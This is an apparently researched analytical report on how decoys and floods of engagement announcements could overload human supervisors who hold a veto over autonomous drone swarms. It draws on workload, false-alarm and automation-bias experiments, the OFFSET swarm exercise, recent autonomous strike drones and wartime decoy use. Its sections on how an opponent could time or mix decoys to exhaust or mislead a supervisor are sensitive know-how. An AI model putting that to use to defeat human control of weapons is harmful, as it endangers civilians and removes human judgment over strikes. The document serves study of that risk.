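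Among the participants overwhelmed in the busier session, one concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to manage all four and missed six. This comparison involves only two people, but it agrees with the queueing result that a server loses less work by dropping hopeless jobs. For a supervisor with a veto, dropping jobs would mean knowingly letting some attacks go ahead unreviewed. The quieter session overwhelmed nobody, because the gaps between events gave participants time to recover.

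In the busier session, participants scored worst with the active level. Its warnings of future busy periods led them to keep rearranging the schedule while drones needed help elsewhere. A display meant to relieve an overloaded supervisor can therefore take up more of their attention.

### The 36 percent fall in predicted capacity

Researchers on human-robot teams estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise with a quantity called fan-out. Neglect time, NT, is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to put it right. In the simplest version:

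fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can fly for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of attention, a person can look after nine others in the meantime, or ten in all. This assumes that the person turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the time WT that a drone waits in a queue or with an unnoticed problem:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the drone in the example also waits a minute each time, the estimate falls from 10 drones to 5.5.

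Cummings and Mitchell put the data from the busier session into both formulas. Including the waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by 36 percent under management by exception. The largest of the four reductions was 67 percent and this was the smallest, so it was not a penalty for using a veto. Automatic arming and firing left the participants with fewer delays, but they still had delays caused by problems they had failed to notice.

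The figure is also an extrapolation. Every participant supervised exactly four drones, so nobody observed what happened with three or six. The estimate for management by exception comes from three people, each with one busy session, so one unusually inattentive person could have changed it a good deal. Cummings and Mitchell warn that having so few participants limits how far the results apply. They also assume that the drones work independently, but decoys could break that assumption by making several drones need attention at the same moment.

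Earlier experiments do not settle whether a veto works better than consent. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review work by Ruff and colleagues on people supervising up to four drones, and report that consent gave better performance and awareness than management by exception. But Cummings and Mitchell describe the results of the two studies as mixed, with an advantage for consent in the first and no difference in the second. The MIT experiment cannot settle the question either, because its nearest equivalent to consent was the active level, where the software proposed changes to the schedule and the participants still had to carry out each attack.

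### Sixteen missiles and the 70 percent mark

In a larger experiment with more weapons, published by Cummings and Guerlain in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (Jones and Guerlain, 2004) describes the weapon, a version of the Navy's Tomahawk missile that operators can send to a new target in flight. Participants had to reassign missiles to urgent targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty.

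With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues therefore gives 12 as the number of missiles one person could control. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar decline when the number of aircraft rose from 10 or 11 to 17.

The number of vehicles alone is a poor measure of a supervisor's workload. Twelve missiles that rarely need a new target may be easier to supervise than three drones that send frequent attack notices. Pilots of drone light shows and delivery drones already manage many aircraft at once because the aircraft need few decisions from them. A field exercise with a swarm of 100 robots, described in the next section, raises the same issue on a military scale.

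Utilisation is a better guide because it measures how much of the supervisor's time is occupied. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance declines significantly once a person is busy more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite two further studies in support of that threshold. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings reached a compatible result with 74 participants who supervised a mix of unmanned vehicles. Vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier.

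If the 70 percent mark applies to a veto, an enemy would need considerably fewer decoys. A supervisor who can review six announcements a minute reaches the mark at 4.2 a minute. If two real targets appear each minute, two or three decoys a minute are enough to reach it, whereas the coverage ceiling falls only with more than four.

Performance may drop because people think less clearly when they have no time to rest, but queueing could also explain part of the decline that Cummings and Guerlain observed. The waiting-time formula in the previous section predicts long waits at the same utilisation even for an operator who never tired. With ten-second reviews and random arrivals, the share of announcements that wait more than 20 seconds rises from 18 percent at 50 percent utilisation to 38 percent at 70 percent. If queueing does cause part of the decline, adding the 70 percent mark to a queue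 model as a separate human weakness would count the same problem twice.

The threshold also comes from a different task, redirecting missiles, which requires operators to compare routes, targets and timing. A veto may require only looking at a picture, so the same percentage may not apply.

### Sudden changes in the size of a swarm

A flood of decoys would probably begin suddenly, after a period when the supervisor had little to do. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska et al., 2026) tested how people react when the number of drones they have to watch changes suddenly.

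The 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map, each drone in one of four colours. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared, and the participant had to report its colour afterwards. Participants also rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared clips with the same number of drones according to whether the previous clip had more, fewer or the same number.

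In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two drones at a time. These small changes had little effect on accuracy, but they affected how hard the task felt. People tended to report a higher workload after a decrease than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. After an increase, they reported an equal or lower workload.

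In the second study, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed in size by up to 16 drones. Accuracy was lower after the swarm grew by eight than at the same size without a change, and higher after it shrank by eight. This held for every pair of sizes that differed by eight, but there were only three such pairs in each direction. The pattern seemed to persist with larger changes, while the differences in workload disappeared. One participant said that going from a few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance".

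Hunt and colleagues think that a large change startles people and resets their state of mind. If they are right, a supervisor would find twelve announcements a minute harder to judge just after a quiet spell than after several minutes at that rate. This would give an enemy another reason to use decoys in bursts, besides the overlapping veto windows.

The experiment supports this only indirectly. It suddenly changed the number of drones on the screen rather than the number of decisions, and each clip asked for a single answer with no deadline to stop an attack. Participants did not have to tell real targets from false ones, and wrong answers had no consequences. They were also members of the public with a few minutes of instruction, whereas a trained crew might expect a flood and be less startled by it. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of the monitoring and that operators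 would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They also cite earlier research in which people controlling drones did better with a varying workload than with a constant one, so changes in workload are not always harmful.

### When most alarms are false

The problems described so far come from a lack of time or attention. Decoys may also change how supervisors judge the announcements they do examine, because people learn what to expect.

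The best-known example is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms respond less often or more slowly to the next alarm. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the percentage of alarms they expected to be true. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

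A supervisor can match the percentage in this way without picking out the right alarms. Suppose that one announcement in six is valid, as in the earlier example with two real targets and ten decoys. A supervisor who allowed one attack in six at random would veto 83 percent of the decoys and 83 percent of the real targets, so discrimination between them would be zero.

False alarms do not always have this effect outside the laboratory. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined recorded warnings of possible collisions at American air traffic control centres. Almost half of the warnings were false, but the study found no sign that controllers ignored warnings more often or reacted later where false ones were more common. Controllers can check a warning against the aircraft tracks on their screens, and they have often seen the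 conflict developing before the alert. A drone supervisor with an independent view of the target might be similarly resistant to the effect of false alarms, but would have less to check the classification against if shown only the picture that fooled the classifier.

The cry-wolf effect is also hard to apply to a veto. Someone who disbelieves an ordinary alarm, such as a smoke detector, can ignore it, and if the alarm is false, no harm results. But under management by exception, a supervisor who believes that an announced target is a decoy has to veto the attack to stop it. Many false announcements could make the supervisor quick to veto. They could also make the supervisor stop looking at announcements, in which case the swarm would attack by default. The alarm experiments cannot show which reaction would be more common, because their participants did not have to act to prevent a false alarm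 from causing harm.

Experiments on visual search come closer to the judgment a human operator makes when deciding whether to veto. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it has attracted attention because airport screeners and radiologists also search for things that are rarely there.

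People who almost always give the same answer may miss rare targets simply because they press the key too soon. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the prevalence effect disappeared. Later experiments with simulated luggage still found many misses when people could correct themselves, so hasty key presses are not the whole explanation. Whether a miss was due to haste matters less for a swarm than for an airport, because a supervisor could withdraw a hasty veto if the drone was still nearby but could not undo a strike.

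In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010), people searched simulated luggage for weapons. They reported weapons in harmless bags more often when 98 percent of bags contained a weapon than when half did. In a second experiment, the researchers gradually raised and lowered the share of bags with weapons over 1,000 trials. Participants' readiness to report a weapon rose and fell with that share, but their ability to tell harmless bags from those with weapons did not change.

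### When nearly every announcement is correct

A good classifier creates the opposite situation to a flood. If 19 in 20 announcements are valid, the supervisor mostly confirms that the software is right while looking for a rare mistake. The results of the search experiments imply that he or she will miss many of those mistakes, and research on automation supports this.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that pointed out most of the events requiring a response. The gauges were always accurate, and the participants knew this. When the aid did not point out an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for participants without it on the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted,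 participants followed the wrong advice about 65 percent of the time.

Vetoing a mistaken attack similarly requires a person to reject a recommendation. Under management by exception, doing nothing has the same result as following the wrong advice. This would probably make errors more common, though the experiment did not test it.

The order of successes and failures also matters. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, compared an aid of constant reliability with one that alternated between high and low reliability. People were much worse at noticing the constant aid's failures, but only when they also had other tasks. When monitoring was their only job, they detected nearly all the failures. A supervisor might therefore stay alert if watching announcements were the only task, but might not if the job also included planning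 routes and answering the radio.

An experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, described in the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, fits these results. Simulated combat drones proposed attacks, and an operator had to accept or reject each one. The operators got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", so they destroyed more objects that were not targets when the level of automation was higher.

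### How the mixture changes a veto

Signal detection theory can turn these findings into a rough prediction. Suppose the supervisor forms an impression of how real each target looks, measured on a numerical scale. Decoys average 0 and real vehicles average d′ (pronounced "d prime"), both with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d′ is, the easier it is to tell decoys from real vehicles. The supervisor allows an attack if the impression exceeds a threshold k and vetoes it otherwise.

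The threshold that produces the fewest errors depends on the mixture:

k = d′/2 + ln(false targets / valid targets) / d′

With equal numbers of each, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. When decoys are more common, the threshold rises, and the supervisor needs a more convincing picture before allowing an attack. The table uses a d′ of 2, which gives 84 percent correct decisions when the numbers are equal.

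| Share of announcements that are valid | Real targets wrongly vetoed | False targets wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 68% | 1% |
| 1 in 6 | 42% | 4% |
| 1 in 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 in 6 | 4% | 42% |
| 19 in 20 | 1% | 68% |

Only the mixture and the threshold that suits it change from row to row, while the supervisor's eyesight and skill stay the same. People do not follow the formula exactly, but the experiments by Wolfe and his colleagues found shifts in the same directions.

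Time pressure adds to the problem. In the earlier example with two real targets and ten decoys a minute, coverage was 50 percent and the supervisor judged every reviewed announcement correctly, so discrimination was 50 percentage points. If the supervisor instead has a d′ of 2 and uses the threshold for that mixture, the supervisor vetoes 48 percent of all decoys and 21 percent of all real targets, and discrimination falls to 27 points with the same coverage. Hurrying would probably also lower d′, which would reduce discrimination further.

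Shifting the threshold is reasonable, because if most announcements concern decoys, a doubtful object probably is a decoy. But the formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong for weapons, since a strike on an ambulance is far worse than a missed tank. A corrected formula multiplies the ratio of false to valid targets by how many times worse a wrongful attack is than a wrongful veto. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad and 19 announcements in 20 are valid, the best threshold lets through 25 percent of the false targets instead of 68 percent, but the supervisor also vetoes 9 percent of the valid ones.

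Instructions alone may not produce this caution. Participants in the flight simulation often followed the aid even though they knew the gauges were reliable.

### An opponent who chooses the mixture

An enemy that understood these tendencies could exploit either one. To protect real vehicles, it could show the swarm enough decoys to get the supervisor into the habit of vetoing. This works only if the supervisor has time to review the announcements, so a moderate number of decoys might protect real vehicles better than a very large number.

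A supervisor who has become quick to veto would also be more likely to stop an attack on an ambulance, if they reviewed it. The risk that decoys pose to civilians therefore comes mainly from attacks that supervisors never review.

The reverse strategy is to let the swarm build up a record of correct announcements and then introduce decoys, or wait for the supervisor to stop looking closely. An enemy would be unlikely to sacrifice its own vehicles to create such a record, but an effective swarm would create one in normal use. Undiscovered decoys can also add to it, because the supervisor will remember each strike on one as a success. Civilians face the greater danger in this case, because a supervisor who expects every announcement to be right may let a rare mistake pass even with plenty of time to check.

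How quickly an enemy could move a supervisor from one habit to the other depends on feedback. People in search experiments usually learn at once whether an answer was right. A swarm's supervisor might learn hours later that a target was a decoy, or never. The supervisor's expectations would then depend on reports from other units, briefings and guesses about what the drones had hit. An enemy could influence some of those sources, but it could not control expectations as precisely as an experimenter controls a series of pictures.

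None of the experiments described here included such an opponent. The MIT simulation and the clips of disappearing drones followed a script, and in the search experiments the researchers set the share of targets. An opponent could notice that the supervisor has begun to veto everything, wait until the supervisor is busy with another drone, or switch decoys when one kind stops working. To test those moves, researchers would need to let one participant use a limited stock of decoys against another who holds the veto, and record which announcements the supervisor examined and how well the supervisor judged them.

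## Human supervision of swarms in field exercises and in war

Laboratory participants supervise simulated drones from a desk. Field exercises add real robots that get in each other's way, run out of battery and lose radio contact. The best-documented exercise suggests that one person can direct far more machines than the laboratory limits imply, but that person's job was not to veto attacks. Nor was it the human's job in most swarms and strike drones that armies and companies used or tested in 2025 and 2026, so fewer systems have a human veto that decoys could overwhelm than the general alarm about autonomous weapons might suggest.

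### One commander and a hundred robots

The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for missions in cities. The last of its six field exercises took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report how two people performed as commanders of one team's swarm and conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

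The commander stood in a room out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town, with icons for the vehicles and the things they had found. The commander rarely steered a vehicle and mostly ordered group tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could choose nearby vehicles with the right cameras. The robots planned their own routes, tried to clear blockages and flew back when their batteries ran low. Much of the mission followed a plan written beforehand, and the commander only had to start each phase.

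*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations that still cites the OFFSET result, explains why such delegation is necessary. A person giving one instruction at a time cannot choose routes, prevent collisions, assign objectives and restore radio links for every aircraft before the situation changes again.

The swarms combined real vehicles with simulated ones. On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in one shift, at most 30 of them simulated. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and told the commander which buildings to search. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET team, which divided the human work into five roles. Its swarm commander set objectives, and a separate operator turned them into tactics. "A single human" therefore means that one person gives orders to the robots while other people support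 that person.

### A workload estimate every five seconds

Adams and colleagues collected data during twelve shifts. Rain forced four into a hotel conference room, where the whole swarm was simulated. The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks used 30-second stretches of these readings to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The researchers added a value for visual workload and combined all five with equal weight into a score from 0 to 100, which they updated every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

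Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that threshold. That is 3.1 percent, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2, and either figure amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours.

The overload was concentrated in a few periods. On 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes counted as overload. The longest unbroken spell, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, while the commander was trying to get simulated vehicles to carry out orders during trouble with the communications network. At 12 engagement announcements a minute, the rate in the queueing example, 51 announcements would have arrived in that time. An overloaded supervisor might still have examined some of them. However, a low average over 17 hours is weak evidence that a supervisor could cope during the few minutes an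 enemy might choose for a burst of decoys.

The commanders had bigger complaints than the number of robots. Both found it tiring to pick individual vehicles by hand, and one felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to do it. The same commander recalled giving orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." If a 30-second veto countdown started on the drone, a delay like that would use up the whole window before the supervisor saw the announcement.

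The workload figure is rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the score used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. A flood of decoy pictures would mainly increase visual workload, and the score could not register that increase. The noise meter also failed on every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Stress raised the score because it increased the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which the software partly counted as physical effort. The commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the software's score.

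Both commanders had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. A soldier just out of a training course would probably find the same swarm harder to manage.

On the last shift the two commanders worked together and split their part of the town into east and west. The commander wearing sensors never reached overload and said the arrangement reduced the workload. The other felt busier, having to talk more and work out whose orders had caused something near the boundary. Two supervisors with vetoes would have similar trouble with targets near a boundary or drones that cross it, so adding a second supervisor might not double the review capacity.

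### Tags in place of targets

The organisers marked the objects in the town with AprilTags, printed patterns that a camera can read like a QR code. A tag could stand for an enemy fighter, a non-combatant, a bomb or a piece of intelligence. When a robot read a tag, the software looked up the tag's number in a table and put the matching icon on the commander's display. Some objects also had Bluetooth beacons, which let robots and simulated enemies disable each other.

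A readable tag left almost no doubt about what an object was supposed to be. Nobody had to tell a tank from an inflatable copy, so the exercise provides no evidence about how well that can be done. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects may make more false identifications. They think this could increase the commander's workload, but the size of the effect "can only be hypothesized".

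The commander would also have had little evidence for checking an identification. The team tried live video in earlier exercises and found it not very useful outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings there was no live feed. A supervisor with a veto over a similar swarm might have to judge a target from an icon and a label, which show only the classifier's conclusion.

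The biggest difference from a veto is that the commander chose when to issue tactics. Between 10:19 and 10:20 on the visitors' day, the commander issued fourteen, which Adams and colleagues call a very high number, and the workload estimates soon rose into the overload range. That rate is similar to the 12 announcements a minute in the queueing example. But a commander who fell behind could leave a building unsearched for a few minutes, while a supervisor cannot postpone strikes to catch up on vetoes, because the swarm and the enemy's decoys determine when the announcements arrive.

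OFFSET is therefore good evidence that a trained person can direct about a hundred robots by giving them group tasks, but it does not show that the same person could review that many robots' attacks one by one.

### Where people decide in current systems

A person can choose an area for the drones to search, approve a particular target, veto an attack the machine has announced, or make no decision after launch. A system can combine these, as when someone draws an area on a map and then has no further part in the mission. The table gives the last human decision that public accounts describe.

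| System | Last human decision | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Auterion's three-drone test, Florida, January 2026 | Authorising the strikes | The company and trade press |
| Shield AI and Destinus trial | Ordering the final manoeuvre | Trade press |
| Helsing's Altra software | Designating a target, where the operator uses that function | The company, through the trade press |
| Ukrainian swarms | Confirming the target | Developers of swarm software |
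| Scaleout's drone test, Sweden, January 2026 | Setting limits and launching, with a pilot on standby | The developer and technology press |
| Ten drones near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Setting a search area and launching | One drone developer |
| Russian drone, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Choosing a destination and a kind of target | Ukrainian investigators |

None of these systems has a publicly documented veto with a countdown. Public sources mostly describe either approval beforehand or no review of individual strikes. Armies may use such a veto without disclosing it, since they have an obvious reason to keep weapon software settings secret.

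### Approving a target

Auterion (2026) announced that on 13 January a single operator at a US military range in Florida had commanded three drones that each destroyed a separate target with an armour-piercing warhead. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* links the test to Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. This is management by consent. The test demonstrated coordinated strikes, and three targets would not have strained anyone's capacity to review them.

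Other companies also describe a human command near the end of the sequence. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* describes a trial by the American company Shield AI and the drone maker Destinus in which a drone carried out its final manoeuvre by itself once the operator gave the command. Janes reports that ground stations running Altra, the swarm software of the defence company Helsing, let a person take control of a drone and designate a target. The Altra case is less clear than the other two, because a person may be able to intervene without having to approve every strike.

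An operator still confirms the target in Ukrainian drone swarms, according to the developers Fink and Westlake. Ukraine's official position, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Reports can make the swarms sound more autonomous than they are. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes small groups of drones with software from the startup Swarmer, which decide among themselves which will attack first and when. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) likewise reports that three drones chose when and how to attack. The order and timing of an attack do not determine what the drones hit.

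The operator's control depends largely on how narrowly the target is defined. An operator who approves an attack on one vehicle has chosen the object to attack. If the operator approves an attack on a trench or a group of buildings, the drones may still have to choose among the objects there, and a decoy can mislead them after the approval. Little is public about how specific Ukrainian operators' approvals are, or how long operators have to look at a target.

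Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions* reports that the German armed forces are trying to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, and aim for a usable system by 2027. Any human review, whether an approval or a veto, takes up part of that time.

### Choosing an area and a kind of target

In September 2026 the technology press reported on a Swedish test in which a drone had picked its own target. The test took place in January 2026 at an event held by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors in Karlskoga. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, stresses that the drone needed no human input or outside communications, while Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that it relied on a map drawn by humans. "NATO-backed" in Amir's title seems to refer to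 the software company, Scaleout, which NATO chose for its innovation accelerator in February 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Amir's story, reports that the drone detected several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but never intervened.

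*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software's developer, Scaleout, explains how a drone chooses its target. The software scores every detected object with a weighted formula, whose criteria people can adjust for each mission, and the drone pursues the object with the highest score. If a better target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again.

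The accounts differ on the drone and its targets. Scaleout's article names the Airolit S1 and lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as target types, whereas InternetUA names BAE's ALMA drone and the engineering vehicle. Scaleout also uses the name ALMA in *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, so the accounts may cover more than one aircraft. They agree that the software, not a person, selected the target.

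The standby pilot comes closest to a human veto among these systems. With a working link and only one drone's attack to watch, the pilot could presumably have stopped it. But neither Scaleout nor InternetUA mentions an engagement announcement or a countdown, and the test was meant to show that the drone could operate without a data link. If one pilot stood by for twenty such drones, the queueing problem would return.

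The evidence for the strike near Bakhmut, mentioned at the start, is weaker. It comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. By his account, as related in Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the drones switched to an onboard AI mode and searched a defined area with no video feed or other connection. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and describes the mission as a one-off.

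On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and its remains killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on the New York Times. Ukrainian investigators think that AI selected the final target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that they found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with object-recognition code that was still readable. The software was trained to recognise propane tanks, and the investigators found no antenna, writes Staples (2026) in *The AI drone that killed on its own*. Without a link, nobody could have called the drone off. The investigators work for one side in the war, but a missing antenna is better evidence than a developer's recollection.

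Weapons of this type predate the current AI boom. According to InternetUA, the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch.

### Decoys where nobody reviews the strike

Decoys can overload a human veto only if someone is supposed to review each attack. When people choose only an area and a kind of target, there is no review queue to overload, so decoys work only if the classifier mistakes them for real targets. A broader original order makes this easier.

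If no one supervises the swarm, an enemy no longer needs to time its decoys. Ten decoys in a minute do more harm than ten in an hour when a person is supervising, but an unsupervised swarm treats each decoy the same way at either rate. The enemy can therefore spread them across the search area and leave them there. If the software ranks its targets, as in the Swedish test, decoys that imitate the most valuable targets may also matter more than a large number of ordinary ones.

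Removing the supervisor does not make decoys less effective. In the queueing example, a swarm of twenty drones with an overloaded supervisor hit about six real targets. With no supervisor, the same swarm would attack everything it found and hit between three and four. An overloaded supervisor also still has some chance of vetoing an attack on an ambulance.

The original order determines how realistic a decoy has to be. If drones are ordered to destroy everything they encounter, almost any object will do. Fooling a drone that looks only for radar vehicles requires a closer imitation. However, a narrow list of targets does not protect people near a target, as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia show. Limits on area and time are a possible safeguard because they reduce what a mistaken drone can reach, but they do not make it better at identifying targets. Decoys can also mislead the commander, who may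 send the swarm to the wrong place if reconnaissance mistakes the decoys for a real unit.

The point at which a human decides may also change during a mission. Scaleout presents its software as modules that users can combine for different levels of autonomy, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. According to *GURU*, DARPA's CODE programme, which let one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, included trials with communications offline. If a swarm attacks unless a human vetoes it, an enemy who can jam its link may remove the human from the decision without using decoys, though the swarm will then attack the enemy's real vehicles as well.

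## Decoys and mass attacks against human crews in war

Armies used decoys against people long before anyone thought of using them against a swarm. In war, unlike in the field exercises, the enemy wants the other side to misjudge a target. The evidence is hard to interpret because a mass attack can strain a defense in three ways. The defender can run out of interceptors, the weapons that shoot down incoming drones and missiles. The sensors can miss an object or misidentify it. The people in charge can have too much to look at. A flood of announcements would work mainly by overloading people, the strain that official accounts describe least.

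### Attackers who struck imitations

The closest wartime parallel to a deceived swarm is an attacker who wastes weapons on imitation targets. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher that Russia badly wanted to destroy. John Hudson reported in the Washington Post that August that Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The copies drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to a senior Ukrainian official, who had an interest in advertising the trick. An American diplomat gave this claim some indirect support by telling Hudson that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

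Ten missiles in a few weeks is a slow rate of fire, so whoever approved the launches presumably had time to study the drone images. They mistook the wooden launchers for real ones, but the decoys did not overload them with targets to check.

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted the mobile launchers of Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. According to the summary report of the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993), aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but there was no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of the objects the crews hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other things that looked like launchers on infrared and radar sensors. There is no reliable count of how many were decoys.

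Those aircrews had direct human control, in its fullest form, because they chose their own targets and released their own weapons. That control did not help, because the picture did not contain the information they needed. They also came home believing they had succeeded, as a swarm's supervisor might after strikes on undetected decoys.

### Foam and wooden drones that look like Shaheds

Russia uses decoys against defenders on a much larger scale. Since 2024 it has mixed unarmed drones with its Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that it also calls Gerans. The Gerbera decoy has a foam body, and the Parodiya decoy has a wooden one. Foam and wood reflect radar poorly, so both types carry a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that focuses incoming radar waves and, with a reflective backing, returns them towards the radar. This makes the drone's echo much larger. According to Maurin,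 the echo is close enough to an armed Shahed's for defenders to treat the decoy as a threat.

Reports differ on how many of the drones are decoys. In October 2026, Maurin repeated a media figure of 50 percent. He also linked to an article from the news agency Ukrinform with a headline figure of about 60 percent Shaheds and 40 percent decoys, attributed to Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force. Maurin did not say which months either figure covers, and the proportion may well change from one attack to the next.

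Maurin puts a decoy at under $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times what the decoy cost, and a $3 million missile raises that to 300 times. Ukraine therefore developed cheaper interceptors, including the $2,500 Sting drone. A defender could use four Stings on one decoy and roughly break even. Ukraine also makes a long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences. Maurin sells decoys and has a reason to favour such comparisons. The comparisons also leave out the damage an armed drone does if the defender chooses not to fire.

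Decoys can use up a defender's limited supply of interceptors. Suppose that 100 drones approach, half of them decoys, and that the defender has 60 interceptors that never miss but no way to tell the two kinds apart. On average, the interceptors destroy 30 armed drones and 30 decoys, and 20 armed drones get through. If the 50 armed drones came alone, none would get through. With 40 decoys and 60 armed drones, an average of 24 armed drones get through. The crew's attention does not affect these results, because even a whole day to study the screen would not help the crew tell decoys from armed drones.

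Very convincing decoys may even simplify the crew's job. If a Gerbera and a Shahed look the same on radar, studying each one is pointless, and the crew can shoot at whatever comes closest. A decoy takes up more attention if a careful operator can recognise it with some effort. A defender with thousands of cheap interceptor drones, at $2,500 each, may run short of people to launch and guide them before running short of drones.

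The war in Ukraine gives good reason to think that decoys use up interceptors. They may also use up crews' attention, but Maurin concedes that this is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require data on how long crews look at each object and how many objects they never get to.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Mistakes by air defence crews are closer to the supervisor's problem, because somebody at a screen had to judge whether the software had identified a target correctly. The best-documented mistakes involve Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, which killed three airmen in friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that US Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in that campaign.

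The first loss came on the night of 22 March, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed a missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a transponder that answers a coded signal, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

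The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which blamed a chain of failures:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
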